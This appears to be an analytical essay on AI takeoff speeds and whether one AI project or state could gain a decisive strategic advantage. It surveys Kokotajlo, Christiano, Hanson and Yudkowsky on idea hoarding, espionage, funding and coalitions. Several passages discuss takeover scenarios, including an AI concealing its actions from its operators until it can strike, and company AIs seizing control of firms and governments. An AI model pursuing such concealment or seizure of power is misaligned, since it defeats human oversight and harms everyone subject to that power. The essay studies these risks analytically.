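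Kokotajlo's 2021 review restates the third premise as a conjecture that the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage shrinks in proportion as technological progress speeds up. He supports it by suggesting that a 30-year lead was not enough for much of human history but became enough during and after the Industrial Revolution. Sharman's account of the earlier period fits the claim that 30 years was not enough then. But the comparison shows at most that the necessary lead got shorter, while the step from 30 years to 0.3 years requires that it shrink in proportion to the speedup. Kokotajlo acknowledged in the comments that his model was "a bit janky" and that data on this point would be a valuable confirmation.

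Uneven acceleration could also help the leader. In the 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo argued that if one country's AI made it progress 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still be working at human speed and would take months or years to dissect its products and learn how to make them. By then, the products would probably be obsolete. The essay's author replied that copying a product should speed up at least as much as inventing one, since the copier starts with more clues and can use AI too. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might become almost 100 times faster if the rival had equally good AI, but he was thinking of a rival with no AI, or with AI that was six months behind and would speed up the work much less.

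## Does a lead keep its length when everyone speeds up?

Even if a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive during a takeoff, a project still has to keep it while everything around it accelerates. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo listed factors that might change the length of a lead. Spies and leaks could shorten it, and so could losing income by not selling discoveries. But the leader can use ideas that nobody else has, attracts talent and investment more easily, and may collect more data as more people use its product. Large companies also often lobby for rules that hold back their competitors. Together, these factors made a lead look more likely to grow than to shrink. However, the list left out the effect of acceleration itself, and when Kokotajlo added it in January 2021, he concluded that his original argument was wrong.

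### The toy model

He reasons from a simple model in which several projects search for ideas. A project that finds an idea can share it with all the others or hoard it, so that they have to discover it themselves. Each project progresses at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use, which is all the shared ideas plus those it has hoarded.

Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader hoards 100 and the follower hoards 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the follower 1,010, so the leader is 90 ideas ahead and discovers new ones about 9% faster. If both keep hoarding, the gap widens.

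In 2019 Kokotajlo used an earlier version of this model to answer the objection that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, the leader only needs to be ahead of each other project separately. The other projects may together discover far more than the leader, but it can use whatever they publish.

### Ideas and months

Kokotajlo confused an ideas lead, the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks, with a clock-time lead. He showed that the ideas lead grows, but he assumed that the clock-time lead would last.

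If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, a lead of 100 ideas puts the leader one year ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same lead puts the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would now need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

If all projects hoard everything, the leader does get these extra ideas, and its lead in clock time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds earlier is still three seconds ahead at the top. The lead in time stays fixed whenever a project's speed depends only on the ideas it already has, even if growth is hyperbolic, because the follower passes each point on the leader's path at the speed the leader had there.

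The result is very different if most ideas are public. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from the public pool. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

Suppose the leader is one year ahead when progress runs at 100 ideas a year. Progress then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, of which the leader finds 100 and keeps them secret. The follower gets only the 900 public ideas each year, so the leader's 100-idea lead now amounts to less than six weeks. A year later the leader is 200 ideas ahead, which is still less than twelve weeks. At this pace, it would take eight years from the speedup to rebuild a one-year lead, and any further acceleration would shorten the lead again.

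The model also has a more general solution. Suppose the leader hoards everything, while n equally productive rivals share everything. If P is the number of public ideas, H is the leader's hoard, and k is the rate at which a project turns the ideas it can use into new ones, then

dP/dt = n·k·P

dH/dt = k·(P + H)

With more than one rival, H/P settles at 1/(n − 1), whatever its starting value. With ten rivals, the leader ends up with 11% more ideas than each rival and finds 10% of its new ideas in-house, which is the split in Kokotajlo's example. Even if the leader started with twice as many ideas as each rival, it would have only 25% more once the public pool had doubled three times.

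An 11% advantage is about 0.15 of a doubling, so the leader is eight weeks ahead if the pool doubles every year and two weeks ahead if it doubles every three months. With only two rivals, the leader ends up with twice as many ideas as either, a lead of one doubling. In the long run, the leader's position depends on how much of its progress it makes itself, and hardly at all on how far ahead it started.

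The leader's relative advantage grows without limit only if the leader is at least as good at using existing ideas to produce new ones as all its rivals combined. This is close to the objection Kokotajlo originally set out to answer.

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader makes only a small fraction of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. In the comments he wrote that because leads shrink automatically in this way, a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff. He thought his argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. A commenter considered this too harsh, because the correction changes how long leads last but does not rule out a decisive one. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was still possible,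 and was puzzled that his corrected model seemed to conflict with history, in which he saw many rapid takeovers and a growing concentration of power.

### How much must the leader discover itself?

Kokotajlo did not calculate how large the leader's in-house share would have to be, but it can be roughly estimated. An industrial year here means the amount of progress the world made in one year of the industrial era, so three years at 30 times that speed bring 90 industrial years of progress. The table is based on the assumption that the leader makes this much progress, while the follower starts level with it and has only public ideas to work with.

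| Share of its progress the leader keeps to itself | Follower's progress (industrial years) | Leader's final lead (industrial years) | Time the follower needs to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 9 | 4 months |
| 20% | 72 | 18 | 9 months |
| 30% | 63 | 27 | 15 months |
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 3 years |

A leader that keeps 30% of its progress to itself comes close to the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo thought sufficient for conquest in the industrial era, while one that keeps 10% falls far short. A head start makes little difference, because being three years ahead before the takeoff, when progress still ran at industrial speed, adds only three industrial years to the final lead.

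In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that a takeoff lasting several years could be uneven, with 30% of the strategically relevant research happening in a single corporation. He thought that such a share at the beginning would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He gave no calculation, so the 30% figure's agreement with the table may be a coincidence.

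His 30% is also a share of the world's research, while the table uses a share of the leader's own progress. The two are equal only if everyone else publishes everything. If one company does 30% of the world's research and the others keep half of theirs secret, the company can use 65% of the world's new ideas, and almost half of those are its own. Its rivals' secrecy makes the company more dependent on its own research, but the rivals also find it harder to keep up with one another.

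The calculation leaves out the follower's own secret progress. If the leader keeps 27 industrial years of progress to itself, but the follower has made 18 years of progress that the leader lacks, the net lead is only nine years. Rivals may also rediscover what the leader is hiding. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the leader's growing stock of ideas, which in the toy model would help it discover new ones faster.

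The size of the lead depends as much on the assumed speed of progress as on the share the leader keeps to itself. At 10 times industrial speed, three years bring only 30 industrial years of progress, so the leader would have to keep all of it to itself to gain a 30-year lead. At 100 times, three years bring 300 industrial years of progress, and keeping 10% would be enough. But this last result probably overstates the leader's advantage. In the toy model, a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas in-house ends up with only 11% more ideas than its rivals, however long or fast the takeoff is. A 30-year lead may therefore mean less after 300 industrial years of progress than it did in the industrial era.

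A commenter on Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in clock time. Counting ideas doesn't rescue the original argument, even though a lead in ideas doesn't shrink when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo had already assumed that the clock-time lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, which is the same as requiring a fixed number of ideas. If an industrial year is worth 100 ideas and dominance requires a 30-year lead at industrial speed, the leader must be 3,000 ideas ahead. The follower would need 30 years to find those ideas at industrial speed, or 0.3 years at 100 times that speed. A leader that enters the takeoff 100 ideas ahead and leaves it 100 ideas ahead still needs 2,900 more to dominate.

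Another commenter asked what would happen if ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If projects share nothing with each other, the lead stays the same length in clock time, because the project behind goes through the same slowdown after the same delay. But the commenter expected each capability to have its own easy discoveries, so progress would come in bursts whenever a project took up a capability that others had neglected. Projects in different circumstances would choose different capabilities, and one might gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability without being ahead in general.

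In that case, a single figure for the lead could be misleading, because one project might be a year ahead in designing weapons but a year behind in manufacturing them. Kokotajlo replied that taking over the world may require many capabilities. The bursts might then average out, so the projects' overall ability to take over would grow smoothly and fairly evenly. He wasn't sure, but thought it an important question to model.

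### Do secrets escape faster too?

The table assumes that the leader keeps its secrets. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common, because they depend on people. A spy may still need years to rise through an organisation, however quickly its researchers work. His review uses the same idea to explain why no country gained a decisive strategic advantage during the Industrial Revolution. Spies then had decades to steal from an entire economy, whereas an AI company can keep its ideas inside one organisation and needs to do so for only a few years or months.

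The size of the lead depends heavily on how fast secrets leak. Suppose again that progress is 30 times as fast as in the industrial era for three years and that the leader keeps 30% of it to itself, but that each secret reaches the follower after two years. At the end, the leader still has the secrets from the last two years, which are worth 18 years of industrial-era progress, compared with 27 if nothing had leaked. If leaks also became 30 times faster, each secret would last only about 24 days, and the leader would be ahead by about seven months of industrial-era progress.

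A commenter on the 2021 review raised this argument again, suggesting that if secrets leak at a constant rate while research accelerates, they become easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He predicted only that a decisive strategic advantage is "probably" more likely in an AI takeoff than it was in the past.

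His historical example was the Soviet atomic bomb, which came four years after the American one despite the spies inside the Manhattan Project. The details suggest that the Soviets stole information quickly but were slow to use it. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was possible, and a spy got its report to Moscow by October. The Soviet leadership did nothing with it, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 but made it a crash programme only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

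Even then, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reckoned this had saved them a year on their first reactor. They did not find large deposits in eastern Germany until 1946. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them to mine or look for uranium.

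Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book on the Soviet project, reports that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets the method for detonating the bomb and a sketch of its components with their dimensions. The best estimates are that without this help the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of testing one in August 1949. By those estimates, espionage shortened the American lead from six or seven years to four.

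Stalin's crash programme took four years, about as long as the United States needed to get from Roosevelt's decision to explore a bomb in October 1941 to the first test in July 1945. Most of the remaining lead therefore came from the late Soviet start. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that even excellent spies may not close a gap quickly, but it doesn't show that secrets leak slowly.

Theft might help a follower more in AI than in nuclear weapons, because someone who stole a finished model and had enough chips could run it without having to obtain a material like uranium. Improving the model could take longer. One reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 essay doubted that a follower who stole the leader's source code could learn to use it as skilfully as the leader within 0.3 years. Another expected such learning to speed up along with the rest of innovation.

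Knowledge can also start to spread much faster between companies. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major new products in the United States and measured how long each was on sale before competitors began to enter its market. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute this largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and also to the growth of markets.

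Competitors thus arrived about ten times sooner, while the doubling time of world output fell only from about 40 years to between 15 and 20. This is evidence that knowledge doesn't spread at a fixed human speed. It is weaker evidence about what happens when companies hoard discoveries, because competitors could buy and study these products, which rivals can't do with a discovery that an AI company uses only in-house.

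In the 2025 discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that leaks would become rarer in absolute terms once AI did the research, because humans would no longer know the most important secrets and a human spy could not join a workforce of AIs in a data centre. He expected it would be easy to stop AIs from leaking, and that a country further into the takeoff would be much harder for its rivals to hack.

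Davidson, who wrote *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, agreed that spying and hacking would decline but thought they accounted for only a small part of technology's spread. He guessed that selling and publishing mattered more. His example was o1, an OpenAI model that performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question. The essay claims that OpenAI's announcement, which included a graph of this effect, was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce.

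A follower with weaker AI would still need time to use such clues. Kokotajlo estimated the follower's handicap from AI 2027, a takeoff scenario he called his "extremely unconfident best guess". In that scenario, when the leader's AI makes algorithmic progress 100 times faster, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson found it plausible that copying would be too slow under these conditions, but added that followers would get AI about as good as the leader's once software progress ran out, and might then catch up if industrial expansion still had many years to go.

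Hoarding also works differently for a state than for a company. A company's managers can decide to keep a discovery in-house, but a country contains many companies that want to sell theirs. Davidson's essay argues that the American government would have to block many of these sales even though they would raise the country's output, and that it could not realistically stop foreigners from obtaining a chip or a robot and taking it apart. He thinks a government might make the effort if a small group had seized control of it, or if the United States and its allies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries, for which existing export controls on AI chips are a start. A state can draw on the research of all its companies, so it may make a larger share of its progress at home than any one of them makes in-house, but its secrets can also leak in many more ways.

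## How have proponents of slow takeoff answered?

In *Takeoff speeds*, a year before Kokotajlo's essay, Christiano granted that a project 12 months ahead of its rivals might have a decisive advantage. He thought this would be rare, because getting 12 months ahead in an accelerated world would be about as hard as having had airplanes 30 years before anyone else. This comparison assumes progress 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo also converts months into decades, so the two roughly agree on how long a decisive lead would have to be, but they disagree about how common such leads would be. Kokotajlo had in mind today's technology projects, where he considers a one-year gap normal, while Christiano had in mind the past, when hardly anyone got 30 years ahead in an important technology.

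If developers share most of their discoveries, a one-year gap shrinks as progress speeds up, and Christiano's comparison is about right. Christiano needed a further argument to rule out a company that relies on its own secrets, and he gave one in 2019 in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay.

### Does hoarding pay?

In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project can use only public ideas and its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets is ahead. Christiano objected that companies also pay to use other people's secrets. A company that buys a chip benefits from the chipmaker's private discoveries without learning them. A project that hoards its secrets instead of selling products that use them could buy chips too, but it has given up the most obvious way to earn the money.

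Christiano thought trade would matter even if every idea were public, because projects also need physical capital. In his view, the ambitious AI projects of 2019 sold little because they had little of value to sell. He expected that once their technology had a large effect on the world, the projects that traded would progress radically faster than those that used their discoveries only in-house.

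To estimate roughly how quickly this could happen, suppose a project's progress is proportional to its research budget multiplied by the number of ideas it can use. A seller reinvests its income and doubles its budget every year, while a hoarder's budget stays the same. After three years, the hoarder needs eight times as many usable ideas to progress as fast as the seller. In the toy model with ten equally productive rivals, the hoarder's secrets help it find further ideas, but its advantage in usable ideas over each rival still settles at only 11%. The seller's growing budget makes up for that in eight weeks.

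Kokotajlo replied that a hoarder's budget did not have to depend on sales. He wrote that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. He accepted that a hoarder would lose in the long run, but argued that it only had to last a few years and that a company with astounding AI would easily find rich backers.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that backers could keep up. If AI made the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, he expected at least a tenth of world output to go into AI research, and even Google could not pay for a leading project on that scale without making some profit in the short term. Kokotajlo came to see this as a strong argument, since the people who could afford the leading project one year would have far less money than those funding AI research the next. A project that hoarded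 its ideas might still have more of them than anyone else, but its lead would shrink along with its share of the funding.

This concession may have been too generous, because whether backers can fund a hoarder depends on where they keep their money. Suppose a hoarder has to match a rival whose budget doubles every year. Over three years it must spend one, two and four times its first-year budget, or seven times in all. If the rival's budget doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold each year, and the total is 273 times the first-year budget. Nobody could pay that out of savings. But if a backer owns shares in the booming AI companies, theValue of those shares may rise as fast as the budget. In that case, shares worth three first-year budgets at the outset would fund all three years, whatever the growth rate.

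The cost of hoarding also depends on whether the hoarder must hold out for a fixed number of years or a fixed number of doublings. Holding out through three doublings of the rival's budget costs the hoarder seven first-year budgets if each doubling takes a year, but less than two if each takes three months. Rapid growth would therefore ruin a project that had to stay hidden for three years, but not necessarily one that could finish its work in nine months.

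Wei Dai suggested that a company could also avoid choosing between selling and hoarding. It could sell AI services without releasing any hardware or software that others could copy, as Google sells the benefits of its search algorithms without publishing them. Kokotajlo agreed that companies would obviously do this wherever they could. This has since become common in AI, with customers sending requests to a model on the developer's computers without receiving the model itself.

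Selling services makes customers more productive, and some of them may be rivals. Wei Dai proposed controls to stop people from using the service for AI research, but AI research could be hard to distinguish from other programming. Competitors can also learn what is possible from a product announcement, as Davidson thought they had from OpenAI's announcement of o1. A developer could help its rivals less by renting out an older model and keeping its newest one for its own research.

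This weakens Christiano's argument considerably, since a company can have both the income and most of the secrets. Christiano added that if a company's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world simply by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted that good products would be enough, because the company would attract too much attention and governments would nationalise or tax it, or others would copy it. The company in his own scenario, which hoards its secrets, would face the same danger, because it would need to earn or raise enormous sums without alarming the government of the country it operates in.

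### How much of the world's computing power would a company need?

Christiano also disagreed with Kokotajlo about what drives AI progress. Kokotajlo thought it came largely from rare, talented people talking to one another, which would make it easy to keep inside one building. Christiano thought most progress came from computing power, energy, data and other software, and that talented individuals would matter even less as AI became a larger part of the economy. He conceded that if such people did still drive progress by then, a sufficiently well-coordinated cartel of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

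Kokotajlo asked whether computing power might produce the same result, with the project that had the most of it pulling ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano took him to mean a project with more computing power than all the others combined. In a world where a large part of all spending goes to computers, such a project would itself account for a large part of world spending, and Christiano thought "coalition of states" would be a better name for it. The only exception would be if computers were absurdly cheap for something that was about to let their owner take over the world, but other buyers would normally bid up the price.

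For example, suppose the world spends 20% of its output on computing for AI, the upper end of what *Hyperbolic takeoff* considered practical. A project with more than half of the computing power would spend over 10% of world output, which is more than any country produces except the United States and China.

Kokotajlo had meant only that the leader would have more computing power than any other project. He believed that DeepMind had the largest computing budget of any AI project at the time, though it was a tiny fraction of the world's total. This kind of lead is much easier to get, but also much weaker. If the leader has 15% of the computing power and ten rivals have 8.5% each, the leader has nearly twice as much as any one rival, but the rivals together have nearly six times as much as the leader.

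A modest lead of this kind might still be decisive if large projects were much more efficient than small ones. Christiano answered that investors would then have every reason to combine the small projects into a large one, and that it would be a gigantic market failure if they did not. He did not rule out such a failure, but he wanted an explanation of why it would happen.

There are some plausible explanations. Competition authorities may block mergers, governments may refuse to let foreigners buy their leading developer, and founders may not want to give up control. Investors also cannot price a discovery that a company has kept secret. In an ordinary industry, they have years to notice that one company is far more productive than the rest. With doublings of a few months, markets could undervalue the leader for as long as it needed, even if they would eventually correct the mistake. Christiano's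 argument is therefore strongest at the beginning of a takeoff and weakens as the doublings get shorter.

### Could the followers combine?

Gradualists often add that if one project did get ahead, the others would unite against it. Kokotajlo thought the others would struggle to keep their research from the leader, which could otherwise combine all of it with its own. He thought they would need something like a universal embargo, and that anyone with enough political power to enforce one could instead annex the leader or shut it down. He also thought only a coalition run by a few people, such as the heads and boards of its member companies, could prevent leaks.

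Christiano expected the coalition to look much like the present world economy, but with a smaller share of income going to labour and more unequal wages. Its members would not need to agree on a plan, because they would already be trading with each other. The leader could pay to use their technology like everybody else, but if it refused to sell its own, it would have less money to do so.

Kokotajlo's embargo would not have to be watertight, even on the assumptions of his own toy model. Suppose the leader does a share a of the world's research and nothing leaks from it, while the followers share everything with each other but keep a fraction w of their discoveries from the leader. For every new idea in the world, each follower gains 1 − a and the leader gains 1 − w(1 − a). The leader's advantage in ideas stops growing when these are equal, which happens when

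w = a/(1 − a)

| Leader's share of world research | Share of their discoveries that followers must keep from the leader |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |

If the leader does a tenth of the research, the followers can let almost nine-tenths of their discoveries leak to the leader without falling behind. If the leader does 30%, which Kokotajlo later thought would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, they must keep nearly half secret. A leader with no access to the followers' discoveries can keep up only if it does as much research as all of them combined. These figures assume that the followers share all their discoveries with one another, which competing companies would be reluctant to do.

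Kokotajlo had a good reason to think that even partial secrecy would be difficult. One company can keep secrets from the rest of the economy with some effort, but in a coalition that covers much of the economy, somebody will leak or sell them. This puzzled Christiano, because Kokotajlo also expected spying to speed up less than research, which should make spying less important. Kokotajlo replied that spying would be more rewarding than ever, even if the number of successes did not increase 10- to 100-fold.

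Both could be right, depending on what the spies take. If research becomes 100 times faster and spies steal ten times as many individual discoveries, the proportion they steal falls to a tenth. But a spy who copies a finished AI model gets the benefit of all the research that went into it, which is worth more the faster research has been going.

The followers could also withhold things that are harder to steal than ideas, such as chips, manufacturing equipment or electricity. This could slow the leader if Christiano is right that computing power drives most progress. A missing shipment of chips is also easier to notice than a leaked idea. An embargo would work much less well if the leader already had the hardware it needed, or if Kokotajlo is right that a few talented people matter most.

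Kokotajlo also doubted that the followers would want to combine. He noted that the second to tenth most powerful states could always gang up on the most powerful one, but usually don't. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength, and pointed out that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might gain a decisive strategic advantage. His example of the Axis powers suggests that states do unite against one trying to conquer them, but the alliance that defeated Germany took years to assemble. If the followers wait for an attack, a lead of a few months could end, or prove decisive, before they agree on anything. Christiano's version avoids this problem because trade is already going on, but trading partners have not promised to defend each other.

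### Would a slightly weaker AI be good enough?

Followers who keep up must also be able to resist the leader. According to the reconstruction in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, Christiano expects no single winner because the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they can fight back fairly effectively and will soon reach the leader's current level. By contrast, the wiki suggests that even Christiano would expect one side to win if an AI capable of improving itself suddenly appeared in today's world, where nobody else has anything like it.

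Christiano claimed that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would bring almost as much growth and military capability. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this step massively invalid, because having 95% of the technology often gives much less than 10% of the effect. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but nowhere near a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

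Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees. He argued that evolution did not select them for being useful in the way that humans are, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can and will not pass up such large gains. Yudkowsky replied that a small evolutionary change to an ape's brain had nevertheless brought success in a huge range of new tasks, so such changes exist, and AI researchers may come across one too.

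Yudkowsky's business example is a weaker objection than it seems, because a slightly inferior army can still fight, whereas the second-best shop gets little business when customers can all choose the best one. His stronger example is an AI that hides the meaning of its actions. If it can hide only 95%, it has to wait, because its operators would notice the rest, but if it can hide everything, it can strike. Some military operations also work only above a certain threshold of capability. A follower with 95% of the leader's capability could fight well in a long war of production, but the missing 5% may be decisive if the outcome depends on one surprise attack of this kind.

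Christiano's reply also depends on the world changing a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive, so that many groups already have strong AI and are on their guard. The researcher Eric Drexler, whom Issawiki quotes, similarly finds it extremely implausible that humanity will face high-level AI without first having weaker AI that could be decisive in the hands of a resourceful group. Any fast takeoff would then probably begin in a world already far into a slow one. This helps the followers prepare, but the dangerous period could also begin earlier, with people in charge of the systems.

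AGI may arrive before the world has changed as much as Christiano expected. A commentator who wrote after the publication of AI 2027 observed that the world was clearly not yet transformed in Christiano's sense, so people who expected AGI within a few years were expecting what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. His reassurances about a crowded field of nearly equal rivals were not meant for that case, though he put its probability at about a third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

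### Hanson's expectation of dispersed growth

The economist Robin Hanson, who sees economic history as a series of eras of exponential growth, argued for gradual progress long before Christiano did. He accepts that the doubling time of world output may fall to days, but expects many participants to share in the growth.

In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, Hanson argued that powerful systems depend much more on a large stock of knowledge and tools built up by many people than on a few brilliant insights. He expected AI to be messy and have many parts. No company would invent it on a particular day, any more than one company invented industry. Each company would make a few of the parts and buy the others, so a company ahead in one part would depend on companies ahead in others.

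Suppose a system has 20 equally important parts whose contributions add up. If one company makes one of the parts twice as well as anyone else, its whole system is only 5% better. To be twice as good overall, the company would have to make every part twice as well, or discover something that improved all the parts at once. Yudkowsky expects such a discovery, so the disagreement between the two is about what intelligence consists of and has little to do with the speed of the economy.

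Christiano regards Hanson as a typical proponent of slow takeoff but disagrees with many of his more detailed claims. He thinks they distract from the best argument, that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers Hanson's view less relevant because he expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

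Hanson's argument about parts does not depend on uploading, but machine learning has weakened it as well. A single large model can now write essays, translate and program, and only a few companies train the best ones. His argument fits the rest of the industry better. Developers still depend on other companies for chips, electricity and much of their equipment, and none could continue for long if these suppliers refused to sell.

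### Companies and states

Christiano acknowledged that his arguments about trade and size do not apply to the largest countries. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agreed that a major power might pull ahead in technology until it could easily win a war, and that this would tend to take less and less time as growth accelerated. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had thought they disagreed about this. Kokotajlo also considered a decisive strategic advantage significantly more likely if a state was involved.

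A state can solve the hoarder's funding problem by taxing. Kokotajlo imagined a government that lets its economy boom by using publicly available AI and spends part of the proceeds on a secret project. The project's budget grows as fast as the economy, and no domestic company can outgrow it, because they all fund it through taxes.

Foreign competitors do not pay the tax, however. If the economy would otherwise double every year and growth is proportional to reinvestment, a tax that takes a tenth of it stretches the doubling time to about 13 months. After three years the economy is 6.5 times its original size instead of eight times, and an untaxed rival that started at the same size is 23% larger. That loss seems tolerable if the secret project succeeds. Keeping the discoveries inside the country may be harder. Kokotajlo recalled that England had passed laws to stop its early industrial technology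 from leaving, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. A single secret project should leak less than the whole English economy did, though the booming economy around it would be as exposed as England's was.

One commenter thought that agreement about states conceded very little, because something already almost as large as the rest of the world can often dominate it, just as everyone in the world but one could dominate the remaining person. For this commenter, the special worry about AI was that something tiny might dominate the world. Another commenter replied that if AI let the United States do what Britain did in the nineteenth century, it would hardly matter that the United States was already large.

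Kokotajlo thought the agreement also left room for companies, since small groups often gain control of large ones. He usually imagined that a company's AIs, whether built or bought, would take over the company first. Once it controlled the American government, the company would have a state's resources without having to grow as large as one, which avoids Christiano's point about size.

A leading company would first have to win control at home, against courts, voters, rival companies and the security services, and its country would then have to be far enough ahead of other states. Better AI might produce more persuasive arguments in a day, but it wouldn't speed up elections or court cases, and other domestic companies would have similarly persuasive AIs within a few months. A company with a three-month lead could easily lose it before winning over the government. It would have a better chance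 if the government already depended on its systems, or if officials invited it in to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

Power may also become more concentrated without anyone seizing it. A later commenter on the 2019 exchange questioned Christiano's expectation that a future coalition would look like today's economy. If world output grew a hundredfold, the revenue of Google, the chipmaker TSMC or OpenAI might easily grow 50 times as much as that of typical companies. Even if the American government helped run the leading developer, a single member of OpenAI's board might have more control over the future than any company director has today. The introduction to the 2025 interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes a more extreme outcome, in which a handful of AI systems effectively control the robot armies and the information people see.

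Christiano could accept much of this and still be right that no company will conquer the world by keeping its discoveries to itself. If a leading state's army and administration depend on one developer's AI, the state may have the decisive advantage while the developer, or its AI, decides how to use that advantage. Whether the government could replace that developer would depend on how far behind the next developer was and whether officials could still check what the systems were doing.

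## Which doubling time matters, that of AI software or that of the economy?

AI software already improves much faster than the economy grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly developers reduce the computing power they need to train a model of a given ability. One estimate is a threefold reduction each year, which doubles software efficiency every seven and a half months. A more recent estimate is tenfold, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. World output doubles about every 23 years.

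Little of this progress has reached the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. AI research could therefore speed up greatly in a few laboratories while world output hardly changed.

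### Is world output a good measure of takeoff?

Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of economic output because he considered it a good barometer of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. Kokotajlo disagreed. He thought the date to worry about was the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI capability would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two might result from different advances and follow them after different delays. A system that can write malware or win over officials may need only weeks to do its damage, while one that can run factories can't speed up growth until there are factories for it to run.

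Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on such analogies, and Sharman's account of the same conquests is another reason for caution. One of Kokotajlo's readers added that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo forced businesses into costly reorganisation, which can reduce output at first.

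Kokotajlo also described two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In one, businesses take years to adopt new technology. Weaker AI systems cause plenty of alarm and many groups have strong AI before anything irreversible happens, but annual growth in output still jumps from 3% to 300%. This takeoff is gradual in the ways Kokotajlo cares about, yet it fails the test. In the other, a government and a technology company pool their computers and build an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy quickly but clever enough to defeat its opponents, so the point of no return passes before output has doubled over any four-year period.

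Christiano was not persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he replied that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy and profit from each system in the months or years before a much better one arrived. If so, economic output would lag only a little behind AI capability. This is plausible for software that customers can start using the same day, but less so for products that need regulatory approval or have to be put to use in hospitals or on building sites.

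Yudkowsky expected that economic output would never show the acceleration. Rob Bensinger, reconstructing Yudkowsky's view in his own words, pointed out that Christiano's forecast requires AI to become good enough to double the economy without leading to superintelligence within the next four years. It also requires people to use AI for a wide range of economic purposes, and regulators to let them.

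In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, the same as in 2018. Kokotajlo put it at about 70% in the everyday sense of "fast" and 85% under Christiano's definition, for Bensinger's reasons. Their disagreement was partly about when AGI would arrive. Christiano said that if it arrived within ten years, he too would expect a very fast takeoff, probably lasting about a year and very likely more than two months, with no time for broad economic effects first. He did not think the arguments for such an early date were solid.

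Kokotajlo later applied the definition to a claim that a slow takeoff had already begun. He still expected a fast one, because he thought superintelligence was only a few years away. Earlier systems would have too little time to double the economy, and after superintelligence arrived, output would double in a year or less. On this view, the short doublings begin in software and appear in economic output late, if at all.

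### The software feedback loop

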